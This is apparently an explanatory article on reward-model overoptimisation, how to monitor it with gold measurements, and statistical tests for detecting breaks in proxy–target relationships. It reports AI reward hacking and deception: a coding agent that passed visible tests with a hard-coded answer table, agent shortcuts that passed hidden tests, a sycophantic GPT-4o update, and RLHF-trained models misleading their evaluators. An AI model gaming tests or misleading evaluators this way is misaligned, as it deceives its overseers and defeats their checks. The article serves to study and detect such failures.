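| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | not run |

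The numbers are median true rewards over five runs. For the language model, the action and occupancy penalties are equivalent because each answer is a single action. The advantage of χ² over KL is small there compared with the variation between runs, but it is large for diabetes, where the action penalty did not improve on the base policy. In the pandemic, the better penalty in the table achieved only about a tenth of the possible improvement.

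Each entry for a penalty uses the strength that gave the best true reward, but a developer who can't measure the true reward can't choose the strength this way. Laidlaw and colleagues found, however, that χ² and occupancy penalties worked over a wider range of strengths, so the choice matters less for those penalties.

### The overoptimisation curves of 2022

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* reported the first careful measurements of a target rising and then falling as a proxy for it is optimised harder. Human judgements were too expensive to collect at every level of optimisation, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton replaced them with the scores of a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on those labels. They optimised a language model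 against each proxy, either by choosing the best of n answers or by reinforcement learning, and measured the gold model's score as optimisation increased.

They described pressure by d, the square root of the KL divergence. For small changes, KL grows with the square of how far a policy has moved, so its square root behaves more like an ordinary distance. Two formulas fitted the gold reward, with a and b estimated separately for each method:

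best of n: gold reward = d(a − b d)

reinforcement learning: gold reward = d(a − b log d)

Suppose a = 1 and b = 0.25. For best of n, the gold reward peaks where the slope of its curve, 1 − 0.5d, is zero, which is at d = 2. This corresponds to a KL divergence of 4, or about the best of 148 answers. The gold reward is 2 × (1 − 0.5) = 1 at the peak and falls to zero at d = 4. For reinforcement learning, the slope is 1 − 0.25 log d − 0.25, which is zero when log d = 3. The peak is at d = e³, or about 20, where the KL divergence is about 400 and the gold reward is about 5.

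The reinforcement-learning peak is very sensitive to b. Lowering b from 0.25 to 0.2 moves this peak from 20 to 55, but moves the best-of-n peak only from 2 to 2.5. A modest error in fitting b could lead a team to stop far too early or far too late.

Gao and colleagues attribute an early loss of slope in the gold reward to regressional Goodhart and most of the later decline to extremal Goodhart. The gold reward fell more slowly with larger proxy models, and it peaked at almost the same KL for policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. Reinforcement learning used far more KL than best of n for the same effect, but the two methods looked similar when plotted against the proxy score, so KL is not a fair comparison of optimisation pressure between them. A KL penalty acted like early stopping, since the gold reward depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point.

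*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the problem persists in methods that train a language model directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. The reinforcement-learning formula still fitted when GPT-4's judgements replaced the gold reward, and its typical error was half that of a quadratic curve in KL.

Gao and colleagues found that training the proxy on more comparisons helped, but they could not describe the pattern cleanly. Aouad and colleagues derived a formula from a model in which rewards are normally distributed. If the proxy learned from M comparisons and the KL budget is K, the best achievable gain grows roughly as √min(log M, K). A KL budget much larger than log M therefore adds risk without increasing the achievable gain.

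Tests of the dependence on M used between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold reward, compared with 99.0% for log M and 57.1% for M itself. For the larger proxies, √log M predicted better than log M. Because of the logarithm, adding data raises the theoretical ceiling slowly. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises it by only about 37%, even if every comparison is relevant to every prompt. These tests selected or reweighted answers from a fixed model, so they do not establish that the same law holds for policies that change during training.

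### What benchmark scores predict

Developers can test a reward model before using it, usually with a benchmark that presents pairs of answers and counts how often the model scores the better one higher. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found only a weak positive correlation between this accuracy and the performance of the optimised policy. Reward models with similar accuracy could produce policies that performed differently.

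Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, studied overoptimisation using 14 reward models and mathematics problems whose answers they could check. They measured it as the area between the fitted proxy and gold curves, divided by the area under the gold curve. They then calculated r², the share of the variation in this measure that a benchmark design could explain, for each of 16 designs.

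One design paired correct solutions by people with incorrect ones by an early version of GPT-4, as the popular benchmark RewardBench does for mathematics. This design had an r² of 0.03 with one of the two language models. Comparing three correct and three incorrect solutions from a variety of models raised the r² to 0.94. Length was part of the problem, because human solutions averaged 219 tokens (words or pieces of words) and correct machine-written ones averaged 407. A reward model could therefore often identify the human solutions by their length, without judging the mathematics.

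The new measure also predicted performance after reinforcement learning, with r² above 0.7. Its agreement with best-of-64 results on the same problems is weaker evidence of its value, because the measure comes from best-of-n selection on those problems. It also requires more than 500,000 model runs for each reward model. The designs that predicted overoptimisation best were not the best predictors of final performance. One with an r² near 0.9 for overoptimisation reached only 0.74 for reinforcement learning, while another exceeded 0.83. With just 14 reward models, small differences between designs mean little, but the gap between 0.03 and 0.94 is too large to dismiss.

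### Locating the breaking point in advance

Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that general-purpose AI needs a principled limit on optimisation because nobody can tell beforehand when more optimisation will start to harm the goal. They reason that human goals are too vague and dependent on context to write as a formula, so the difference between the proxy and the goal cannot be specified either. This means that nobody can know the shape of the difference's tail, which determines whether more optimisation helps or harms. They add that a proxy for complex preferences leaves many things unconstrained, which makes the strong form of Goodhart's law a plausible default.

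The lack of a formula is a smaller obstacle than this suggests, because people can judge single answers without one, and each judgement gives a value of the error. Proxy scores are also informative and take almost no effort to collect. Among 100,000 answers from the two examples in the first table, about four heavy-tailed scores would exceed 30, while normal ones would hardly ever exceed 7. But such samples cover only what the current policy does. Training can lead to outputs that no sample contained, where the error could be of any size, so no guarantee is possible without assumptions.

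Gao and colleagues chose their best-of-n formula after seeing results up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000. This forecast was possible because their gold measurement was a model they could run as often as they liked, and because the same smooth curve continued to apply. They warn that the curve may not hold for systems that can deliberately manipulate the proxy. Teams with gold measurements from similar earlier runs can try to forecast onset in the same way, though their margins of error will probably be wide because the reinforcement-learning peak is sensitive.

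The evidence that the strong form is the default is mixed. In all five environments that Laidlaw and colleagues tested, optimising the proxy without a penalty led to a lower true reward than the base policy achieved. But they took three of those environments from earlier work on reward hacking, so the set is not a fair sample of proxies. Kwa and colleagues found no clear heavy tails in the reward models they tested.

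Optimising a proxy that omits something valuable doesn't always cause a net loss. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth examines a theorem by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell that when resources are limited, fully optimising a proxy drives every feature it omits to its lowest possible value. In Neth's example, value is happiness plus beauty, and the proxy is happiness alone. Optimisation ends with 4.25 units of happiness and no beauty. This is a loss for someone who started with 3 units of each, a total of 6, but a slight gain for someone who started with 2 of each, a total of 4. The outcome depends on the starting point and on how far the neglected feature can fall.

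Maier and colleagues suggest limiting optimisation, either by stopping early to leave a safety margin or by restricting the model's capacity. But setting a safety margin requires knowing the point where the proxy fails, which by their account nobody can locate. Developers can still choose a low limit out of caution, but they have to measure the target as optimisation pressure rises to find out whether the limit was low enough.

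## Choosing a second measurement and a statistic to watch

Measuring the target as optimisation pressure rises requires a source of gold measurements and a statistic that compares them with the proxy. The optimiser must not train on the gold measurements or select by them, because they would then become another proxy. The common sources differ in cost, delay and the errors they share with the proxy.

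| Source | Cost | Delay | Errors it may share with the proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human audit | High for every item | Hours to days | Overrating answers that merely persuade people |
| Independent judge model | Very low | Minutes | Mistakes common to language models |
| Delayed outcome | Low per user, but needs many users | Weeks or longer | Usually few, though other causes affect it too |
| Hidden tests | High to write, low to run | Minutes | Cases that neither set of tests covers |

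Language models are far cheaper judges than people. *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (2026) puts human evaluation at $5 per judgement. Specialists cost more, and oncologists' labels can cost up to $500 an hour, according to *Metric Match* (2026). In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) had several models make the same 5,003 judgements. The most expensive of their three fast, lower-priced language-model judges cost about $20 in total and took 16 minutes. At $5 each, human judgements would have cost about $25,000.

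Paid human raters do not necessarily measure the right thing. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) used 1,600 news summaries that three experts and five crowdworkers had rated separately. One judge model's scores had an average correlation of 0.55 with the experts' ratings and 0.04 with the crowdworkers'. The crowdworkers agreed well with each other, so their ratings were not noise. But differences between the 16 systems that wrote the summaries explained only about 1% of the variation in the crowdworkers' ratings, no more than chance would produce, compared with 18–34% for the experts. A team that used the crowd panel to compare systems would have reliably measured something other than the differences between them. Teams can easily run Narayanan's check on any new panel by calculating how much of the variation in its ratings comes from the difference they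 care about. The data do not establish that the experts were right, and the experts also saw each other's first-round scores before rating again.

People can also make the same errors as the proxy, particularly if it was trained on human approval. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), training on such a reward raised approval of a model's answers to questions by 9.4% but barely improved their correctness. The evaluators' error rate rose from 40.8% to 48.2%. An auditor who only reads an answer can be misled in the same way, so auditors need time and tools to check facts or run code.

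### Hidden tests and delayed outcomes

For software, a team can hide some tests from the system that writes the code. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) had coding agents build 30 programs, from a small file parser to an operating-system kernel. The agents could run visible tests, each of which checked one feature. The hidden tests combined the same features, for example in a database query that joins two tables, groups the rows and filters the groups. Every model scored close to perfect on the visible tests, but hidden scores differed widely. One agent wrote a real C compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. Later in the same run, it produced a "compiler" that was a 2,900-line table of stored answers, which passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. The search procedure chose the table because its visible score was higher.

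Hidden tests drawn from the same pool as the visible ones have the same gaps, so keeping them secret is not enough. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) hid a random 30% of the existing tests for each programming problem, up to 10. On 145 clearly specified problems, six solutions by the agent Claude Code passed the visible tests and failed a hidden one, but two of these were honest attempts. Another three solutions used shortcuts that passed every test. A judge model that read the code did better, with one false alarm and no known misses on the clear problems. However, the sample contained only 12 true cases, and people mostly reviewed solutions that some detector had flagged, so the count could omit a trick that every detector missed.

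Delayed outcomes are closer to what the designers want, but measuring them takes time and many users. Kong, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations*, describe a five-week experiment at Netflix with tens of millions of members. It compared members who saw short explanations of why a title might suit them with members who saw none. Explanations raised viewing of titles new to the member by 0.2%, and sessions in which the member found something to play by 0.3%. Because the comparison was with no explanations, the company could not learn from it which explanations were good. An outcome like this is more useful as an occasional check on a faster gold measurement than as a replacement for it.

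### When two measurements agree and both are wrong

Suppose a grader and an auditor both overrate confident answers. Each score is the sum of quality, confidence and its own noise, which are uncorrelated and have variances of 1, 1 and 0.25. The two scores correlate at 2/2.25 = 0.89, but each correlates with quality at only 1/√2.25 = 0.67. If training makes the answers more confident but no better, both scores rise by the same amount, so the audit appears to confirm an improvement in quality that didn't happen.

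Something similar happened in April 2025, when an update made GPT-4o noticeably sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Offline evaluations and small user trials generally looked good, but some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI launched the update anyway and began to withdraw it within days. The trials added little evidence because OpenAI judged them partly by the same kind of rating, so they largely measured what the reward already measured, which was whether users liked the answers. None of the pre-launch evaluations measured sycophancy.

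Replacing one judge model with another often leaves in place the errors they share. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected by chance. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies, so a stronger judge may be less independent.

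Newer models have the same problem. Rao and Callison-Burch also tested Jev, a model that returns probabilities for a fixed set of answers instead of writing text. On Jev's most confident errors, language-model judges made the same mistake in 96% of their verdicts, compared with the roughly 50% expected if errors were independent. The vendors' more expensive models repeated these errors too. Rao and Callison-Burch note that human raters may have followed conventions missing from the written criteria, so the models may share an interpretation of the criteria rather than a defect. A second model would not help in either case.

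A large panel of judges does not solve this. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimated how many independent judges a panel is worth:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

Here k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. Nine models from seven families had φ = 0.391, which gives 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent votes. An unlimited number of similar judges would be worth only 1/0.391, or about 2.6 votes. When all nine gave the same verdict, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges would have been right 99.99% of the time. People disagree on many of the items, but a separate task with pairs of answers gave a similar result of 2.0 votes.

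A second measurement is useful for detecting decoupling if it is often right where the proxy is wrong. Suppose a team has 500 items with known answers, and the proxy is wrong on 50 of them. Judge A is right on 90% of all items but repeats 40 of the proxy's 50 errors, so it exposes 10. Judge B is right on 80% of all items but repeats only 10 of the errors, so it exposes 40. Judge B is therefore the better second measurement, despite its lower overall accuracy.

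### What each statistic can detect

The simplest way for a team to compare the two measurements is to compute the gap, which is the proxy score minus the gold score when both are on the same scale. The team can also use the correlation, the regression slope and the residuals.

Suppose both metrics have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 before optimisation, and their correlation is 0.8. The old line then predicts a target of 0.8 times the proxy, and the residuals have a standard deviation of 0.6. The table gives the values a very large sample would produce after various changes, with residuals measured from the old line.

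| Change | Mean gap | Correlation | Slope | Mean residual | Spread of residuals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.80 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.60 |
| Target falls by 0.5 everywhere | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.8 | −0.50 | 0.60 |
| Slope halves | 0 | 0.55 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.72 |
| Scatter around the line doubles | 0 | 0.55 | 0.8 | 0 | 1.20 |
| Only the top 10% by proxy remain | 0.35 | 0.48 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.60 |
| Only the top 10% remain, and gains stop above a proxy of 1 | 0.95 | 0 | 0 | −0.60 | 0.68 |

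As in the invented road example, a uniform fall in the target changes the residuals but not the correlation or the slope. The correlation drops to 0.55 whether the slope halves or the scatter doubles, but the slope distinguishes the two cases. Halving the slope doesn't change the mean residual while the average proxy score stays at 0. Once optimisation has raised that average to 1, the old line predicts an average target of 0.8, but the actual average is 0.4, so the mean residual is −0.4.

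The gap reaches 0.35 among the top 10% even though the relationship is the same as before, because high scores are partly due to error. The gap works best when the team knows what a healthy gap is. In SpecBench, a correct program passes both sets of tests, so any gap is a bad sign. The gap is also the only practical choice there, because the visible scores are all near 100% and vary too little to estimate a correlation or a slope.

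For most systems, the best main alarm is the mean residual from a line fitted to the two metrics before optimisation, and the slope is a useful second alarm. If the residual alarm goes off at proxy scores beyond the old data, it still needs an explanation, because the old line may never have applied there. Correlation over time has another weakness, which is that two metrics can be correlated just because both trend upwards.

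### The range-restriction trap

Teams often collect gold labels only for outputs that passed the proxy, since those are the ones users see. The correlation then falls from 0.80 to 0.48 in the example, although the slope has not changed. If r is the correlation across all outputs and u is the proxy's standard deviation after selection divided by its value before, the correlation among selected outputs is

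r_selected = r u / √(1 − r² + r² u²)

For the top 10% of a normal distribution, u = 0.411, so a correlation of 0.8 falls to 0.8 × 0.411/√(0.36 + 0.64 × 0.169) = 0.329/0.684 = 0.48. Selection reduces the target variance explained by the proxy from 0.64 to 0.11 but leaves the unexplained variance at 0.36.

Psychologists know the problem from entrance examinations, where only admitted students get grades. *Correcting the predictive validity of a selection test* quotes Cyril Burt, who called it a "time-honoured fallacy" to judge an examination's value for selection by how well it ranks the students it has already selected.

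Pfaffel, Kollmayer and colleagues (2016), in *A Missing Data Approach to Correct for Direct and Indirect Range Restrictions*, give Thorndike's formula for recovering the full correlation:

r = (r_selected/u) / √(1 + r_selected² (1/u² − 1))

Putting in 0.48 and 0.411 gives 0.80 again. The formula assumes a straight-line relationship with equal scatter at every proxy score. These assumptions fail if gains stop at high scores. That is one of the failures a team is looking for, so the corrected figure is weak evidence that a system is healthy. It is safer to compare the correlation in the top 10% of the old data with the correlation in the new top 10%. Labelling a random sample of rejected outputs as well gives the team data across the full range of scores.

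The slope is unaffected by this problem only if the proxy alone determines which outputs get labels. A team that audits the answers users complain about is selecting partly on the target, which changes the slope too.

### No fixed correlation is safe

In 2022, Pan and colleagues published influential evidence that a high correlation between proxy and true reward offers little protection. They built nine flawed proxies in four simulated environments: traffic, a pandemic, blood-glucose control and the Atari game Riverraid. With five of the nine, true reward fell as the controllers became more capable. Correlations over 30 runs mostly stayed high despite this reward hacking. That finding rests on two checkpoints for each controller, one from the first 1% of training and the one with the highest proxy reward, and the correlation was lower at the second.

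A correlation across runs of one controller can miss a drop in true reward from the previous controller, because it only compares the current controller's runs with each other. If a pandemic controller imposes politically damaging lockdowns in every run, true reward is lower in all of them, but the correlation can stay high. This is the uniform fall in the table. The estimates are also rough, since a correlation of 0.80 from 30 runs has a 95% confidence interval of 0.62 to 0.90.

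Later work supports the conclusion but makes the correlation harder to interpret. Laidlaw and colleagues correlated the rewards of individual situations and actions instead of whole runs. On the merging highway, where Pan and colleagues had found a negative correlation across runs, speed correlated with short commutes under human-like driving. Under the optimised controller, that correlation no longer held. A reported correlation therefore means little unless the report also gives the policy that produced the data and the unit of comparison.

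The lower bound on true reward by Laidlaw and colleagues shows why no correlation threshold is safe under unlimited optimisation. For a proxy gain of two standard deviations, the bound stops guaranteeing any true improvement once the χ² divergence reaches 11 at a correlation of 0.8, or 201 at 0.99. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) addresses this by training policies against a set of plausible rewards that correlate well enough with the true one, because the correlation does not identify which of them is right.

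Correlation does give some indication of relative risk. In experiments by Pan and colleagues, very highly correlated pairs of proxy and true rewards did not lead to reward hacking, and negatively correlated pairs led to the most. But a few simulated pairs are not enough to set a general cut-off.

### How many gold labels are enough

Sampling error makes a correlation from a few dozen labels unstable. Fisher's z is a transformation that makes the error easy to calculate:

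z = ½ log((1 + r)/(1 − r))

With n independent labels from roughly normal data, z has a standard error of about 1/√(n − 3), whatever the true correlation is. A correlation of 0.8 becomes 1.099 and 0.5 becomes 0.549, a difference of 0.549 after rounding. To compare two windows of data at 5% significance, with an 80% chance of detecting a real change (80% power), each window needs

n = 3 + 2 × ((1.96 + 0.84)/0.549)² ≈ 55 labels

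The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power. Smaller changes take many more labels.

| Correlation falls from 0.8 to | Labels in each window |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 55 |
| 0.7 | 297 |
| 0.75 | about 1,000 |

Labelling only accepted outputs further increases the number of labels needed. Among the top 10% by proxy, a fall in correlation from 0.8 to 0.5 appears as a fall from 0.48 to 0.23, which takes roughly 190 labels in each window to detect. With 30 labels in each window, as in the 2022 experiments, the test would have 80% power only for a fall from 0.8 to about 0.32.

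Tracking residuals can take fewer labels than tracking gold scores alone. If the target falls by 0.3 standard deviations everywhere, the fall equals half a standard deviation of the residuals, and detecting it takes about 63 labels in each window. Gold scores alone would need about 175, because they include variation that the proxy could have predicted. The correlation would not reveal this fall with any number of labels, because a uniform shift leaves it unchanged. A team can use the same idea to combine a few gold labels with many proxy scores.

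These sample sizes assume independent items and a single planned comparison. Fifty-five answers to the same five prompts contain less information than answers to 55 different prompts. A team that repeats the test every week at the 5% significance level should expect a false alarm about once in 20 weeks.

### A weekly audit of a judge

At Netflix, judge models check each explanation before members can see it, and a failed explanation is sent back to the generator for revision or dropped. Kong and colleagues describe how people then check the judges. Each week, Netflix samples about 300 explanations in fixed proportions from those that passed at once, passed after revision or never passed, with extra weight on new titles. At least three people rate each explanation, and their majority verdict becomes the gold label.

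The audit measures the share of bad explanations that a judge rejects, the share of good ones it passes, and the share of bad ones it rejects for the same reason as the raters. It also scores each rater against the majority. It raises an alert if the judge scores more than two standard deviations below the average rater on any measure. For example, if three raters score 0.94, 0.90 and 0.86, their mean is 0.90 and their standard deviation is 0.04, so the judge must score at least 0.82 to avoid an alert. In a harder week, when the raters score 0.88, 0.80 and 0.72, the threshold drops to 0.64.

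This avoids penalising the judge for items that people also find difficult, but careless rating then makes the audit more lenient. A standard deviation from three raters is also very imprecise, and can easily be a third of its true value or well above it. Some measures also use far fewer than 300 labels. If the raters fail 30 of the 300 items, the share of bad explanations that the judge rejects depends on those 30 alone, and at 0.9 its standard error is 5.5 percentage points.

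The judges never fell below the band during the five-week experiment, so the alarm has not yet been tested on a real decline. The weekly reading nonetheless revealed problems that the agreement scores had missed. Some verdicts depended on how confidently an explanation was worded. Comparisons between stand-up specials could rely on matching tags and ignore very different cultural settings. Other explanations met every required criterion but were still confusing. Because the raters and the judges work from the same written guidelines, they can agree even when the guidelines have a gap. Kong and colleagues report that when such a pattern recurs, experts revise the guidelines and the team retunes the judges to match.

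## Testing logged data for a break

The log of a finished training run or a series of weekly audits contains a proxy score and a gold score for each checkpoint or week. If the relationship between the two scores stayed the same throughout, one straight line should fit the whole log about as well as separate lines fit its parts. Most tests for a structural break measure how much better the separate lines fit and compare that improvement with what noise alone would produce.

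### When the date is known

Gregory Chow's test of 1960 suits a log with one suspect date, such as the day a team replaced its reward model. The analyst fits one line to all n rows, another to the rows before the date and a third to the rows after it. Call the sums of squared residuals S, S₁ and S₂, and let k be the number of parameters in each line, which is 2 for a slope and a height. Zivot (2003), in *Lectures on Structural Change*, gives the statistic as

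F = [(S − S₁ − S₂)/k] / [(S₁ + S₂)/(n − 2k)]

Suppose the log has 60 rows, the pooled line leaves a squared error of 120, and the separate lines leave 50 and 30. Splitting the log reduces the squared error by 40, or 20 for each extra parameter. Dividing the remaining 80 by 60 − 4 = 56 degrees of freedom gives an estimated noise variance of 1.43, so F = 20/1.43 = 14.0.

With two parameters, n rows and normal, independent noise, the probability of an F above f when nothing has changed is (1 + 2f/(n − 4))^(−(n − 4)/2). For 60 rows, the 5% threshold is about 3.2, and an F above 14.0 would occur in about one in 85,000 logs with no change.

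This calculation is valid only if the break date was chosen without looking at the scores. Hansen (1992) warns that an analyst who plots the data, picks the point that looks most like a break and then runs the test may find a break where none occurred. Even the 1974 oil shock fails his standard as a break date for American output, because economists chose it after seeing the slowdown that followed.

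Choosing the wrong break date also weakens the test. Zivot simulated 200 points whose slope tripled halfway through. The F statistic was 374 when the data were split at the true date, but 11 when they were split a quarter of the way through and 18 at three quarters. The test can still detect a break that large at the wrong date, but it might miss a modest one.

Chow's formula assumes the data are equally noisy before and after the date being tested. In his lecture slides *Structural Breaks*, Hansen (2012) prefers the Wald form of the test, which compares the coefficients from the two periods and can estimate the noise separately for each.

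### When the date is unknown

Analysts can also compute F at every possible date and take the largest value, often called sup-F. Dates near either end leave too few rows on one side to fit a separate line, so analysts usually search only the middle 70% of the log. With 60 rows, this gives 43 candidate dates.

The largest of 43 values will be higher than a typical one, so the old threshold of 3.2 is too low. Multiplying the false-alarm rate by 43 would overcorrect, because neighbouring splits share nearly all their data. Donald Andrews derived the right thresholds for large samples in 1993. His corrected table, in Andrews (2003), *Tests for Parameter Instability and Structural Change with Unknown Change Point*, gives 11.72 for two parameters and a search over the middle 70% of dates. That threshold is for the Wald statistic, which is k times F, so with k = 2 the threshold for F is 5.86. An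 analyst who searched all the dates but kept the threshold of 3.2 would falsely find a break in roughly a third of stable logs.

An F statistic of 4.5 has a p-value of about 0.015 if the break date was fixed in advance, but it falls short of even the 10% threshold of 5.0 if it is the largest value found in a search over possible dates.

Large-sample p-values can be unreliable when the sample is small. Hansen tested a seven-parameter forecasting model of American output on quarterly data from 1960 to 2011, and large-sample theory gave a p-value of 0.008. He then kept the predictors fixed, generated artificial outcomes with no break, and repeated the search for a break on those outcomes. This bootstrap gave a p-value of 0.106, which is much weaker evidence of a break. The method also allows for changes in the predictors, which matters in training logs because optimisation changes the proxy's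 distribution, but it requires errors that are uncorrelated over time.

The date with the largest F is the best estimate of when the break happened. But every log has such a date, even one without a break. In Zivot's stable series, F peaked at an unremarkable 2.87. The estimate should therefore come with an interval. For Hansen's output model, one method gave a 90% interval from 1979 to 1982, while another, which is more reliable for small breaks, gave 1981 to 2011. Intervals that span years are too wide to justify looking for a cause in one particular week.

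### Several breaks

Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron extended the search to several dates at once by choosing the set of dates that minimises the total squared error. Trying every combination soon becomes impractical, since four breaks in 500 rows can fall in about 2.6 billion ways. But those combinations reuse the same 125,250 segments. Let S(a, b) be the squared error of a line fitted to rows a to b, and B(j, t) the lowest error for the first t rows with j breaks. Then

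B(j, t) = the minimum over s of B(j − 1, s) + S(s + 1, t)

where s is the row just before the last segment. The computer solves the problem for one break, uses those answers for two, and so on.

Adding breaks always reduces the error, so the analyst also needs a rule for when to stop. Casini and Perron (2018), in *Structural Breaks in Time Series*, recommend starting with a "double maximum" test, which compares no breaks against any number up to a limit. A limit of five is usually enough. The analyst can then settle the number by testing for one more break at a time. Starting with a single-break test is risky when the relationship changes and later changes back, as it might if a team deployed a bad grader for two weeks and then withdrew it. One split fits that pattern badly, so the procedure can stop before finding either date. Schweikert (2022), in *Detecting Multiple Structural Breaks in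 Systems of Linear Regression Equations*, points out that the procedure can also overestimate the number of breaks, which happens in roughly 5% of cases when testing at the 5% level, however long the log is.

### The CUSUM of recursive residuals

Brown, Durbin and Evans proposed a test in 1975 that needs neither a date nor a number of breaks. The analyst fits a line to the first few rows, predicts the next gold score, records the error, adds that row to the fit and repeats. Dufour (1982) describes the results, called recursive residuals, as standardised one-step-ahead prediction errors. Each is

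w = (gold score − prediction) / √(1 + h)

where h allows for the uncertainty of a line fitted to few rows or extended to an unusual proxy score. While the relationship holds, these errors average zero and their running total wanders. After a break, they tend to have the same sign and the total drifts.

In *strucchange*, Zeileis, Leisch and colleagues divide the total by the errors' standard deviation times √(n − k). They compare the result with the boundaries ±λ(1 + 2τ), where τ runs from 0 at the start of the log to 1 at the end. Documentation from the statistical software company Estima uses λ = 0.948 for a 5% test, so the boundaries widen from ±0.95 to ±2.84.

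The plot is easy to read, but the test mainly detects changes in the line's height. If the slope falls while proxy scores are spread evenly around zero, the errors are negative for high scores and positive for low ones, so they cancel when summed. In Zivot's simulations, a related statistic for the height alone, with a 5% threshold of 0.47, reached 13.19 when the height changed but only 0.59 when the slope tripled. A flat CUSUM is therefore weak evidence that the slope is stable. Other versions of the test monitor data as they arrive.

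### Testing the correlation

An analyst who cares about correlation can test it directly. Wied, Krämer and Dehling's statistic of 2012, as Galeano and Wied (2012), in *Multiple break detection in the correlation structure of random variables*, restate it, is

Q = D × the largest value of (j/√T) × |r_j − r_T|

Here T is the number of rows, r_j the correlation over the first j rows and r_T the correlation over all of them. D scales the result for noise and is about 1/(1 − r_T²) for independent normal data. The 5% threshold is 1.358.

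Suppose 400 audited answers have a correlation of 0.80 in the first half and 0.50 in the second, which makes 0.65 overall. The statistic at the halfway point is (200/20) × 0.15 × 1.73 = 2.6, so the test detects a change.

The test assumes that means and variances are essentially constant, and optimisation changes both. Selecting on the proxy restricts its range, which by itself lowers the correlation. Rising averages raise it. Suppose the correlation is 0.50 in each half of a log, but the averages of both variables rise by two standard deviations from the first half to the second. The correlation over the whole log is then 0.75, and the difference looks like a change in the relationship.

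Dette, Wu and Zhou (2018), in *Change Point Analysis of Correlation in Non-stationary Time Series*, first estimate the drifting mean and variance, then test what remains for a change in correlation. They develop the method for the correlation of one series with its own past, but say it extends to two series without further difficulty. For proxies under optimisation, testing for a change in the regression line is usually better, with the correlation test as a supplement.

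### When both metrics climb

In most training runs, the proxy reward and the gold score both rise, which is enough to make them look closely related. Suppose each rises by 0.1 per checkpoint for 60 checkpoints, with independent noise of standard deviation 0.5. Their correlation is about 0.92, even though a checkpoint with a reward above its trend is no more likely to have a gold score above its trend. The correlation between their changes from one checkpoint to the next is zero. Statisticians call the high correlation between the two rising series a spurious regression. It also arises between unrelated random walks.

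Two wandering series can also have a real long-run link, called cointegration. Each may drift anywhere, but some combination of them, such as gold − 0.8 × proxy, keeps returning to a stable level. To test for this, an analyst regresses the gold score on the proxy and checks whether the residuals keep returning to zero. The usual test for wandering needs stricter thresholds here, because fitting the regression line already makes the residuals look as stable as possible.

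If the residuals wander and no break explains it, the analyst should compare the change in gold score between checkpoints with the change in proxy score. Differences also suit the question of decoupling, which is about gains. However, when the gold scores have independent sampling errors, subtracting neighbouring scores doubles the error variance and gives successive errors a correlation of −0.5. Taking differences over ten checkpoints instead of one gives ten times the trend for the same sampling error.

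If the residuals do settle, a regression on differences alone would discard the long-run link. Zeileis and colleagues kept that link in their analysis of American income and spending from 1986 to 2001. They regressed spending on income, then explained each month's change in spending by the change in income and the previous month's residual, which measures how far spending had strayed from its usual relationship with income. They tested this second equation for a break, and the F statistic peaked in 1998. For a training log, the gold score replaces spending and the proxy replaces income.

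If the relationship between two cointegrated series breaks, a single line fitted across the break leaves residuals that look non-stationary, so the series can appear not to be cointegrated. Gregory and Hansen's 1996 cointegration test allows for one break at an unknown date. Casini and Perron warn that break tests on trending series also reject the hypothesis of no break when nothing has broken and the series were never cointegrated. A break test on raw training curves therefore needs to be paired with a cointegration test that allows for shifts.

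A straight-line test also reports a break when the proxy rises to the flatter part of a curve that hasn't changed, as could have happened on the invented road. *Nonparametric method of structural break detection in stochastic time series regression model* (Roy, Podder and Deb, 2024) compares smooth curves from the two periods, instead of straight lines, at the same values of the predictor. But its theory requires a predictor without a trend, so the method suits proxy gains better than a steadily rising reward.

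### Common ways to go wrong

Neighbouring checkpoints share most of their training, so their residuals are often similar and come in long runs of the same sign. If each residual has a correlation of 0.5 with the next, and the correlation fades geometrically, 60 checkpoints contain about as much information about the line's height as 20 independent ones. Correcting for this would reduce an F of 14.0 that came from a shift in height to about 4.7, which is below the threshold for a break at an unknown date.

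Casini and Perron suggest finding the break date with the ordinary test, then recomputing the statistic at that date with a variance estimate that allows for autocorrelation. They caution that false alarms can still be common when the autocorrelation is strong. Spacing checkpoints widely helps. Estimating the autocorrelation from separate lines fitted before and after the break is also safer, because residuals from a single line through all the data look autocorrelated when there is a break. In simulations that Casini and Perron review, one version of the test could lose all its power to detect a shift as the shift grew larger.

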